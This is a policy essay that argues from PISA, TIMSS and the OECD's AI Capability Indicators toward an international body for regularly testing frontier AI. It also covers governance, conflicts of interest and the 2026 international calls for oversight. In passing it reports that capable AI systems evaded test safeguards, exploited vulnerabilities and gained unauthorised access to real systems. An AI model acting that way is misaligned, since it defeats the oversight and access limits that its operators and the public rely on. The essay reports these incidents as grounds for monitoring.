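# Building an International Body to Monitor AI Capabilities: Lessons from PISA, TIMSS and Other International Assessments

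## What international assessments are and why they are proposed as a model for AI

An international assessment is a testing programme that gives comparable tests to samples of people in many countries and reports the results on one scale. The best-known example is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. Governments use such programmes to compare their schools' results with those of other countries and to see whether results are rising or falling. The IEA, a cooperative of research institutes and government agencies, and the OECD, an organisation of governments, run the largest programmes.

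Since 2025, OECD staff have also argued for "a PISA for AI", meaning regular, independent tests of what AI systems can do, with results that a minister could read. In September 2026, more than twenty leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution for AI. A monitoring body that regularly measured and reported what the most advanced systems can do would have few precedents to copy. International assessments are among the closest. They have been run for more than sixty years, with many mistakes along the way.

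### The IEA and the OECD

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) dates to 1958, when a group of psychologists, sociologists and testing specialists met at the UNESCO Institute for Education in Hamburg. It became a legal entity in 1967, according to the University of Gothenburg's *International surveys*. Its first study, in 1960, tested 13-year-olds in 12 countries, and the IEA says the aim was to find out whether larger surveys were feasible. A mathematics survey followed in 1964, and the IEA counts more than 30 comparative studies in total.

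Two of the IEA's studies matter most today. TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, has tested fourth and eighth graders every four years since 1995. About 359,000 fourth graders and 297,000 eighth graders took part in the 2023 round, from 64 countries and six smaller systems such as Ontario and Dubai, according to the IEA's *TIMSS 2023 International Results in Mathematics and Science*. PIRLS, the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study, has tested fourth graders' reading every five years since 2001. The current round is the first in which every country tests on screen, according to the IEA's *About PIRLS 2026*. The IEA has its headquarters in Amsterdam and a data centre in Hamburg, and the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center at Boston College directs both studies.

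The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, began testing later. Its first PISA round, in 2000, had 43 participants, and the 2025 round had 91, according to the *PISA 2025 national report for England*. Participants are officially called "countries and economies" because places such as Hong Kong and Macao take part in their own right. Rounds normally take place every three years, though the pandemic delayed the 2021 round to 2022. Each round tests science, reading and mathematics but covers only one of them in detail. That subject was science in 2006, 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD's *What is PISA*. The OECD also tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving through the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC).

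The IEA samples students by school grade, and its studies distinguish between the curriculum that policy requires, the curriculum that teachers teach and the curriculum that students learn. PISA instead samples students by age and tests whether they can apply what they know to problems outside school. PISA's approach suits AI better because AI systems have no common syllabus to test against, and the useful question is what they can do in the world.

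Still, the OECD and the IEA are less separate than they look, and few people know how to draw samples for these assessments. In 2025 the IEA won the contract to draw the samples for PISA 2029, after the OECD decided to change its sampling contractor for the first time in nine rounds (IEA, 2025).

### One round of PISA

Test designers call the ability they want to measure the construct. PISA's construct for mathematics, for example, is the capacity to reason mathematically and to "formulate, employ and interpret mathematics" to solve real-world problems. A framework is the document that defines the constructs and sets out how the test will measure them. An item is a single question or task.

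PISA 2025 began with a framework, published as the OECD's *PISA 2025 Assessment and Analytical Framework*. An eight-member expert group led by Jonathan Osborne of Stanford University rewrote the science part, broadening it from the 2015 version's focus on "science literacy" to the outcomes of science education in general. Contractors led by the Australian Council for Educational Research then wrote items to fit the framework, and experts from different countries reviewed them. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) require two translators to work independently on each new item before someone reconciles their versions. International verifiers then check the result for every major test language. The test used 54 languages in total, according to the e-Assessment Association's *PISA 2025 delivering secure digital assessment at global scale with TAO*.

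In March 2024 British students took a field trial, which every participating country held to check the test items and translations. Under the standards, each item should get at least 200 student answers in each country's largest test language. For the real test, a contractor normally draws a sample of schools, and a national team draws students within each school. A country using the standard computer-based test needs at least 150 schools and 6,300 students. England's part of the sample was 5,619 pupils in 183 schools.

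The students then sat a two-hour test and filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their lives and schooling. In the computer version, the software chose each new block of questions based on how the student had done so far, so students in the same room answered different questions. To make the answers comparable, statisticians used item response theory, a family of models that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty on the same scale.

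Before a country's results are published, they go through adjudication, a formal review that decides whether the data are good enough to publish and with what warnings. According to the OECD's *Reader's Guide*, a panel of technical advisers and a sampling referee reviewed the evidence for each participant in February 2026. The United Kingdom (without Scotland) had excluded 7.6% of its eligible students, more than the 5% the standards allow, but the OECD accepted its results in full. The database stayed confidential until the first report came out in September 2026, and the OECD will not publish results for English as a foreign language and for digital learning until April and May 2027 (OECD, 2026).

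Altogether, as the foreword to the results by the OECD puts it, more than 760,000 students took part, representing around 33 million 15-year-olds.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

Some of these terms apply directly to AI. An item can be a request to fix a bug in a program, and a construct can be skill at software engineering. The AI field calls the test itself a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. (In education the word has other meanings. The IEA, for example, calls Ontario and Dubai "benchmarking participants".) A benchmark is usually much less elaborate than an assessment. Often a single research group writes it and puts the questions online, and any company can run it on its own model and announce the score without any check like PISA's adjudication.

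Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. There are perhaps a handful of them, and which models count changes as new ones appear.

Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and configuring an AI system so that a test shows what it can do. It has no real counterpart in schools. A model may fail a task when it gets only the question and one attempt, but solve the same task when it can run code, look at the errors and try again. Both results are valid, but they measure performance under different conditions.

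For years, OECD researchers studied AI by asking computer scientists whether current systems could answer the questions in PIAAC, the OECD's test of adult skills. In the 2021 study, the experts' ratings for numeracy diverged widely, partly because they hadn't been told what kind of system to rate. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* explains that some experts had pictured a single system that had to handle every question, while others had pictured a separate narrow system for each type.

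### The OECD's case for "a PISA for AI"

The OECD's project on AI and skills started from a comparison with economic statistics. Policymakers can use the inflation rate without understanding how statisticians build a price index, and the project aimed to develop measures of AI that work the same way. The goal was five to ten measures that non-experts could interpret, that together covered all the important capabilities, and that the OECD could repeat at regular intervals. They should also compare AI with people, because governments want to know what AI means for jobs and schools.

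In the OECD's view, existing benchmarks don't show clearly what AI can do in practice. Its essay *From PISA to AI*, published in June 2025, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The essay says that "no one really knows" whether this means AI is ready for use across the economy. Few non-specialists can interpret such a score, and even specialists struggle to connect it to performance on real work.

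The OECD's proposed remedy comes from PISA. England's PISA report gives the average reading score in OECD countries for 2025 as 461, which on its own is no more informative than 0.893. But PISA also divides its scale into levels and describes what students at each level can do, so the report can add that 31% of students fell below Level 2, a finding that a parliament can debate. For AI, the OECD has so far produced trial ratings on nine five-level scales, called the AI Capability Indicators. The ratings rely on benchmarks developed by others, and on expert judgement where no benchmark exists.

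The rest of the case is about who should do the testing. In the report that introduced the indicators, the OECD calls itself an "independent and authoritative international body" and cites its experience of comparative assessment and its network of computer scientists. The essay cites 25 years of testing 15-year-olds. It presents the indicators as groundwork for a systematic set of AI tests, which it calls "a PISA for AI". The essay's disclaimer states that its opinions are the authors' own, so the phrase is not official OECD policy. The OECD's report does, however, include a plan for a testing programme, with a first workshop in 2026 and the first development work in 2027.

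The essay proposes copying the institution and methods behind assessments like PISA, rather than giving the tests themselves to AI. According to the essay, ChatGPT already beats most students on such tests, and the OECD considers human tests useful for AI mainly as inspiration for new ones.

The complaint about benchmarks is convincing, but the claim that experience with testing students will transfer to AI is much less so. When a student solves a hard algebra problem, a tester can reasonably infer an ability that will help with other algebra problems. PISA's statistics depend on such inferences. The best reason to doubt the transfer comes from the OECD's own experts, who warned that these inferences may not hold for AI, because a system can do well on one task without having a general ability that would help it with the next.

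The OECD argues that a scale based on human abilities will stay meaningful even as AI advances quickly and benchmarks are replaced, because human abilities change little. This works only while AI stays within the human range. As the OECD acknowledges, the scale cannot measure further progress once a system passes its top.

### Where students and AI models differ

PISA measures populations, so an individual student's result matters only as part of an average. Each student tested in 2025 represented about 43 others. A body monitoring AI would be interested in each product individually, and there would be few enough that it could test them all. This would remove most sampling error, which arises in PISA when the students drawn are unlike the rest. But there would be new uncertainty about which version of a model the testers had, how many attempts it got and which tools it could use. Another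 advantage is that an AI model can take the entire test many times, whereas PISA spreads its questions across thousands of students because a student tires after two hours.

A company owns the AI model being tested, so it has far more power over the result than a government has over its PISA score. To raise its score, a government has to work through schools and teachers over many years, and a contractor normally picks the schools that take part. The government can still decline to participate, and the rules let it withdraw its national data before publication. A company can refuse access to its model or offer a version that differs from the one its customers use. If the test runs on the company's own servers, it can see the questions and could train its next model on them. The equivalent for education ministries is teaching to the test, which is slower and clumsier.

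Publication delays also matter more for AI than for education. Between 2015 and 2025 the average mathematics score in OECD countries fell by 22 points, which the OECD equates with just over one year of learning. Because even a steep decline like this takes years, it does little harm that English pupils sat the PISA test in spring 2025 and the results came out in September 2026. By contrast, experts finalised the OECD's AI ratings in November 2024, and when the report came out the following June, a new class of "reasoning models", including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, was already in use but missing from the ratings.

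Faster publication would solve only part of the problem, because the pace of AI also makes field trials less reliable. PISA can try out items on one group of students and use them on another a year later because the two groups should find them about equally hard. Items that distinguished between the best AI systems in a field trial might be easy for all of the best systems by the main test.

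## The bodies that already measure AI across borders

Several organisations already do part of what an AI monitoring body would do. The OECD rates AI against human abilities, a ten-member network writes advice on testing, and a United Nations panel reviews the research. National institutes do most government testing of AI. None of them tests AI the way PISA tests 15-year-olds, with comparable questions on a fixed schedule and results published on one scale. In autumn 2026 two groups of political leaders asked for more, but the leaders of the United States and China joined neither.

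### How the OECD rates AI

The OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators cover nine abilities, from language to handling objects, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages for a search, and level 5 describes AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are meant to mark real changes in what AI can do, beyond better scores on the same tests.

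In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD describes how it rates AI capabilities. Experts collect the available evidence for each ability, such as benchmark scores, competition results or studies of single systems. They judge whether the evidence bears on the ability, then look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have no formal tests, so the experts rely on their own judgement for these, as they also do for the upper levels of the scales. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The team also drafted a scale for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the first release.

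Experts in the OECD's earlier studies disagreed partly because nobody had told them what kind of system to picture. The indicators avoid this problem by counting every kind. Each rating goes to the best systems in the field. These may be robots, language models (the type of system behind ChatGPT) or symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason with explicit rules. The price is that the nine ratings together describe no system that exists. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which gives the state of the art in November 2024, they come from very different machines:

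| Ability | Level (1–5) | Systems behind the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o, at the bottom edge of the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, and social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, for example in logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
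| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in tightly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

This table's ratings for creativity and problem solving differ from those for language models such as ChatGPT. The experts thought language models were typically at level 2 on creativity, and the OECD put them at level 1 on problem solving.

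The OECD is also unclear about how much of a level a system has to master. In the overview, it requires a system to possess "most aspects" of the level consistently and reliably, but in the chapter on method, it describes AI at a given level as able to simulate all aspects of the ability up to that point. The experts found that language models invented facts, lacked well-formed analytical reasoning and could not go on learning as they worked, but still rated them at level 3 for language because they met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter wording, the rating would have been level 2. For problem solving, the experts treated the same tendency to invent facts as disqualifying, even though language models already met some requirements of level 3.

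PISA has less trouble of this kind because it calculates a student's level from the student's answers, and others can repeat the calculation. The AI ratings have no such calculation, so a 3 on one scale may not be the same achievement as a 3 on another. The OECD acknowledges this. Its experts placed AI that no longer invents facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but AI that critically evaluates knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

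These faults would be minor in a rough guide for ministers, but the OECD proposes more demanding uses for the scales. It suggests that level 5 on all nine could define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, and that policymakers could use the scales to check technology companies' claims about their progress.

### Ratings from 2024 in late 2026

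The newest language model the experts considered was a preview of OpenAI's o1, which they judged too brittle to count for much in problem solving. Two years later, this rating is badly out of date. In September 2026, a group of political leaders warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that capable AI systems had recently got around test safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. That takes more than level 1 problem solving, which the OECD reserves for abilities that are "long-solved and uncontroversially trivial" for AI.

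A new set of OECD ratings would almost certainly place language models higher in problem solving. How much higher would depend on how reliable a system must be, and the two chapters disagree about that.

The OECD planned to keep the ratings current with a first update at the beginning of 2026 and monthly polls of an expert panel, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. It also promised to replace the trial version with a full one once it had feedback and a system for updating. The team's priorities for 2026, according to its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, were to keep the indicators up to date and link them to job tasks. New ratings do not seem to have appeared by early December.

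*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's levels on the OECD's nine capability scales with the levels each occupation requires. A small gap means AI is already close to meeting the job's demands. The gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility for complex decisions. The OECD wants the measure to help governments think about the next five to ten years. But if it still uses the levels from November 2024, the gaps will be too wide wherever language models have since improved, and a reader who saw only the list of occupations would not notice.

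### The Network and its advice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on methods for testing AI but does not rate AI systems. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each takes part through a government body. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024 (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

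The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had its present name by February 2026. The new name fits the members' current focus on the science of evaluation. They met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and published a list of agreed practices and open questions two months later. They met again in Seoul in 2026, when they completed their first full guidance document. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes that meeting in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

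The Network's *Best Practice* guidance is for outside evaluators who test AI models with existing benchmarks and have software mark the answers. Someone who had worked on PISA would recognise much of it. Evaluators should begin by writing down the purpose of the test and the construct, for example "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions". They should then survey public benchmarks and check whether each one measures the construct directly or only something related to it. They should also check for saturation, where the best models all score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them, and consider contamination, the risk that models have trained on the questions and so score higher than their ability warrants.

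The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator records each change of prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect. If another AI model marks the answers, people should also mark a representative sample to check that its marking is sound. The guidance also covers how to keep comparisons between models fair.

The only full guidance that the ten members have agreed on so far does not cover how to write new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools, mostly on their own. Systems of this kind are behind the break-ins that alarm governments most. The members point evaluators to other documents on agents, and AISI expects the Network to pay particular attention to agents next.

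The Network's guidance isn't binding, which is harder to fix than a gap in coverage. PISA can leave a country out of its tables at adjudication, but the Network doesn't review whether evaluators follow its advice and publishes no comparable tables. Its guidance may improve individual tests and make careful evaluations easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether this year's models are more capable than last year's.

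This modesty probably helps explain why the United States belongs to the Network. Its government rejects global governance of AI, yet CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's guidance builds on a NIST draft. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will use the Network to advocate for US interests. A body that scored American companies might be much less welcome in Washington, which matters for the choice between a central institution and a looser network.

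Some members have also published short papers. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data, such as test questions about biological weapons or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing such material could help attackers and contaminate later tests. Singapore's paper is about testing a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it. France's paper advises evaluators with little time or money to settle first which decision the results will inform, then run light tests to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile.

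### Who can test and who can only review

AISI and CAISI are the best-known public institutes that test frontier models. Both have tested models before release by agreement with the companies that built them, which gives them access that outsiders lack. But a company can withdraw its agreement, and each institute answers to a single government. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, directed CAISI to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Most of the leading developers are also American, so other governments have to decide how much to trust CAISI's judgement of its own country's companies. PISA faced the same problem with education ministries and dealt with it by having an international contractor draw most of the samples.

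The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the European market, The Next Web reported that month. But these are regulatory powers, and using them to investigate one company's model falls short of testing every leading model each year and publishing the scores.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no laboratory, and assesses how AI is changing people's lives by reviewing research that others have done. UN members committed to creating the panel in a 2024 agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025. Its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts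 wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also reviews existing evidence.

Reviews can show governments where researchers agree, and the UN panel can speak to countries that belong to neither the OECD nor the Network. But if a company never lets outsiders test a model for some dangerous ability, both groups of experts can only point out that the measurement is missing.

### The September call

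In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, headed the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Their reasons included the recent break-ins by AI systems.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds ...".

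That last phrase comes closest to a case for a monitoring body, though the leaders don't explicitly ask for regular measurement. A threshold is useless unless someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and the governments that must act on that finding need to accept it. If a company or national institute announced such a finding today, other governments would be free to ignore it. The OECD's scales couldn't settle the matter, because the experts rate the general state of the art and do so too infrequently.

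Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports count 21 countries. The signatories' countries include Germany, Spain, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the major AI powers that did not sign. The same week, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

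The absence of the United States and China would do more damage to an international AI testing institution than to an education survey. When a country skips a round of PISA, the results for the other countries remain sound. Frontier models come almost entirely from American and Chinese companies, so without those two countries the institution could have hardly anything to test, however many members it had. It could still test the many models that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish for anyone to download, since that requires no government's permission. To test the strongest American models, which the companies keep on their own servers, it would need the companies to cooperate even though their government did not.

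### The Paris declaration

Some of those companies have since promised some cooperation. Nine countries and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google or any Chinese developer. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had stayed out in September. Canada is the only member of the Network whose leader signed both documents.

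The signatories' most useful promises for a monitoring body are to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. They also see a role for the Network in making methods and results more comparable across regions. If they follow through, outsiders could have one place to find results that are now spread across separate company reports.

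A shared format will not by itself make results comparable, because two evaluators can fill in the same form after giving a model different tools and numbers of attempts. PISA's scores are comparable because every country draws on the same pool of questions and gives the test under the same rules. The Paris signatories committed to common technical standards and evaluation tools, which would help, but they set no deadline and named no one to develop them.

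The companies were cautious about outside testing. They committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could decide that a particular test was not appropriate and still keep its word. The French safety group CeSIA has complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint seems fair on testing, since the signatories created no body to check whether companies kept their promises.

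Later that month Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, raised the subject at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026), and pointed to dangers for the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity. He proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share the lessons of incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), which relies on a report by the news agency AFP for the proposal, does not name an organiser or explain how countries would take part. Carney had met China's president, Xi Jinping, the day before. By Canada's account, the two agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but they did not settle on a coordinating body or a timetable.

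On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that countries differ in their ability to deal with the dangers and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

The United Kingdom hopes to go further in 2027 by securing shared principles and standards for AI while it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. China and the United States are both members. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, stated the American position in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

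## Who decides what is tested and who accepts the results

In the 1980s the United States took the opposite position on education, pressing a reluctant OECD to collect comparable data on schools. That work led to PISA. The OECD's members have since agreed in some detail on who decides what PISA tests and who can rule a country's data unfit to publish. An AI monitoring body would need similar agreements, but they would be harder to reach because nearly all the companies it would test come from two countries.

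### American pressure and the origins of PISA

American students had done badly in IEA studies, and in 1983 a federal commission warned in *A Nation at Risk* that the country's schools were falling behind. The US government asked the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) for regular international figures, but CERI's staff cared more about school reform and equity than about statistics. *Where science met policy* (2021) reconstructs the resulting dispute from OECD archives and an interview with Ron Gass, a former CERI director.

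Stephen Heyneman, an education specialist at the World Bank, later described what OECD staff told him when he visited in 1984. At a meeting of CERI's board, the US delegate had demanded "in very direct language" that the OECD collect statistics on what countries put into their schools and what students learned. The staff reacted with "shock, and deep suspicion". They thought such figures would misrepresent school systems and expected the 24 member states to reject them.

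Heyneman's account was second-hand, but Gass remembered the pressure too. He said the Americans made "negative noises about the future of CERI" while they were proposing the programme. He agreed to it on condition that CERI ran it, because the Americans could then hardly close the centre without ending their own project. Other scholars report that the United States at one stage threatened to withdraw its support from CERI. Tes' *How Pisa came to rule the world* summarises the work of Daniel Tröhler of the University of Luxembourg, who also describes a threat to withdraw funding and says most member states opposed the idea.

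France sided with the United States, but for different reasons. On one reading, its left-wing government wanted to know more about opportunities for disadvantaged children, while the United States feared losing the Cold War technology race. In November 1987 the US Department of Education and the OECD held a conference in Washington, where the 22 countries present judged the OECD the best place to develop the new indicators. UNESCO, the UN agency with a formal mandate for education, sent no observers. The Reagan administration had withdrawn the United States from UNESCO three years earlier.

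The sponsors of PISA never had to agree on what the data were for, but they did need a member with enough money and determination to overcome the doubters. No country plays that role in AI. In the 1980s the United States wanted international comparisons because it feared it was doing badly in education. "Internally, you have no basis of knowing whether you performed well," an American official told Education Week (1990). In AI the United States leads, so a common scale would mostly inform its rivals and critics. It may still come to want one, for instance to get an accepted measure of how close Chinese models are, but its motive is weaker than it was in education.

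### The chain of authority in PISA

Five kinds of body now share control of PISA. The OECD's technical standards for the 2025 round give them these powers:

| Body | Members | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governing Board | The 38 OECD countries, Brazil and Thailand | Policy priorities, the scope of each round, the test designs, and whether doubtful national data enter the international database |
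| OECD Secretariat | OECD staff | Daily management, disputes between countries and contractors, and the analysis in the international reports |
| Advisory groups | Outside specialists | Nothing on their own: they advise on sampling, scaling and the content of the tests |
| International contractors | For 2025, a group led by the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), with Westat for sampling and Oxford University Press for the English test | How to write the questions and check the data, and whether to recommend a country's data for publication |
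| National centres | One team for each participant | How to run the fieldwork at home, within the common rules |

The Secretariat has more influence than its formal powers suggest, because it stands between the governments and the contractors. Contractors may contact the Board only when invited, and they need the Secretariat's permission to speak to the public. A national project manager who wants the Board to discuss something has to go through their country's representative. These rules make it harder for a government to pressure the people who write the questions, or for a contractor to lobby the governments that oversee its work. They also leave the Board dependent on the Secretariat for much of what it learns about problems. A body that tested AI for dangerous abilities could not copy the arrangement exactly, because an evaluator who found that a model could help someone build a biological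 weapon would need to be able to tell governments directly.

When a country breaks the rules, the contractors first try to settle the matter with the national team, and the OECD decides if they can't agree. But if specialists find technical anomalies in a country's data, the Governing Board, which represents governments, discusses them with the country and then makes the final decision on whether to include the data in the international database. The country can still use excluded data at home.

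Only 40 countries are full members of the Board, so more than half of the 91 participants in 2025 took a test whose policy others had set. But countries outside the OECD can also be full members, and one of the three vice-chairs for the 2025 round was Brazilian, according to the OECD.

### How the IEA governs its studies

The IEA's member institutions hold the votes. Each appoints a delegate to a General Assembly, which meets every year to set general policy, admit new members and approve the budget, according to the IEA's *General Assembly*. Between meetings, a Standing Committee oversees the work. Its seven members are the IEA's chair and six delegates elected for three years, according to ACER.

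Any institution with a strong tradition of educational research can join the IEA. Its *Membership and Participating Institutions* lists both education ministries, as in France and Austria, and universities and research institutes, as in Denmark and Australia. Belgium has two members, one Flemish and one French-speaking. Research academies from both China and Taiwan belong, which would be much harder to arrange if the members were states. China's academy is a member even though the list names no one running a current IEA study in mainland China.

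The IEA's model also has weaknesses. A research institute can't commit its government to anything, and few institutes have enough expertise. ACER, for instance, is Australia's member of the IEA and led the contractors for PISA 2025, and its staff have directed IEA studies. When the same specialists work on both PISA and IEA studies, each programme has fewer outsiders who could catch its mistakes.

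### Why governments accept the results

Much of PISA's authority comes from having ministers accept the method before they see scores they might dislike. The Board approves the test designs and endorses the technical standards before any student sits the test, and national centres comment on the frameworks and the questions.

Countries also run the tests themselves, through national centres that hold the sessions in their own schools. The common rules are strict, however, and the monitors who visit schools deliberately have ties to both sides, because the national project manager nominates them and the international contractors employ them. A government would therefore find it hard to dismiss the results as foreign interference, and other governments have some reason to trust them.

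Reciprocity probably matters just as much. The governments that write PISA's rules have their own 15-year-olds tested under them. If Japan argued for a stricter limit on excluding students, that limit would apply to Japan too.

### The 2014 open letter

The best-known attack on PISA's governance came in May 2014, when a professor of education and a school principal in New York State wrote to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD official in charge of PISA. In *An Open Letter*, Meyer and Zahedi (2014) argued that the programme was narrowing the world's idea of education to what a test could measure, and that an economic organisation would naturally favour the economic purposes of schooling over citizenship, moral development and well-being. They said that UNESCO had a legitimate mandate to improve education but the OECD did not, and that the OECD's decisions lacked effective democratic participation.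 They also objected to its alliances with companies that stood to profit from any weaknesses PISA found. About 120 people signed the letter at first, and the number later passed 3,000.

The OECD replied that its mandate came from its member countries, as UNESCO's did, and that the Governing Board made the decisions. It denied alliances with companies, saying that it hired contractors through open tenders and that none gained an advantage, since PISA's results were public. It added that PISA measured attitudes, motivation and equity as well as test performance, and that a two-hour test of a small sample could hardly endanger students' well-being.

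The OECD had the stronger case on the formal mandate and the burden on students, but its answer on contractors was weaker. An open tender shows that a company won the work fairly, but not that it has no stake in the findings. In a rejoinder, Meyer pointed to Pearson, which had won the contract to develop the framework for PISA 2015. Pearson said it had also administered 50 million tests in the United States in 2013, and Schleicher sat on Pearson's advisory board. Publishing the results does not remove the conflict of interest of a company that both identifies weaknesses and sells products to address them.

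Meyer also wanted an independent commission, with members from UN agencies and from organisations of teachers and researchers, to observe the test's design and see the data at every stage. The management structure for PISA 2025 includes no such body. The Governing Board oversees PISA on behalf of governments, and teachers and parents have only as much say as their governments give them.

Other critics object that the OECD does too many jobs. The National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, describes a conflict of interest when the same organisation runs the test, analyses the data and draws the policy lessons. In Education Next's *Challenging PISA Again*, a former US commissioner of education statistics complained that Schleicher had lobbied to change American policy, so much that officials protested to Schleicher's superiors. The former commissioner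 was answering personal criticism from Schleicher, so this is one side of a quarrel. The worry is still reasonable, because an agency that recommends reforms may be slow to notice when its own data don't support them.

The institution that political leaders proposed in September 2026 would combine even more roles. If the people who wrote its safety standards also decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, companies could fairly say that the measurers had an interest in finding something to regulate. A separate unit with its own board would be a safer choice to do the measuring, whatever other roles the larger institution had.

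### Technology companies and the test of AI literacy

In 2029 PISA will include a new test of media and AI literacy. The OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy* says the test's purpose is to find out whether students have had chances to engage "proactively and critically" with a world shaped by digital and AI tools. The OECD and the European Commission have also produced a framework for teaching AI literacy, with help from Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, and the wider TeachAI project.

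In *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025) point out that TeachAI's advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They suspect governments and international organisations of promoting these companies' interests, and fear that schools will train uncritical users of AI. They also complain that the OECD decided to go ahead with the 2029 test before the public had had time to comment properly on the framework. By their count, the draft mentioned AI 442 times and teachers ten times.

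They don't show that a company shaped any particular definition or question, and counting words is weak evidence. Advice from the companies that build AI is not improper in itself. But they are right to focus on how AI literacy is defined. A company that helps write the definition can favour skill in using its products over judgement about when not to use them, and no later check of translations or samples would detect that bias.

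The same danger would be greater in a test of AI itself, because the advisers would be the developers of the systems being tested. A developer whose model was good at programming but often got facts wrong would have a reason to want the test to emphasise programming. Evaluators still need to hear from developers, who know how their models fail and which tests have become too easy. A reasonable rule would let companies comment publicly on drafts, as PISA's national centres do within the programme, but leave the decisions to people who don't work for the companies.

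### Who would sit on the board

A board of states, like PISA's, would have the clearest authority but would largely lose reciprocity. Most members would have no frontier developer at home, so they could vote for demanding tests whose consequences would fall almost entirely on the United States and China, which could respond by leaving. Giving every state one vote would make the board fairer for the countries that use AI but less attractive to the two it most needs.

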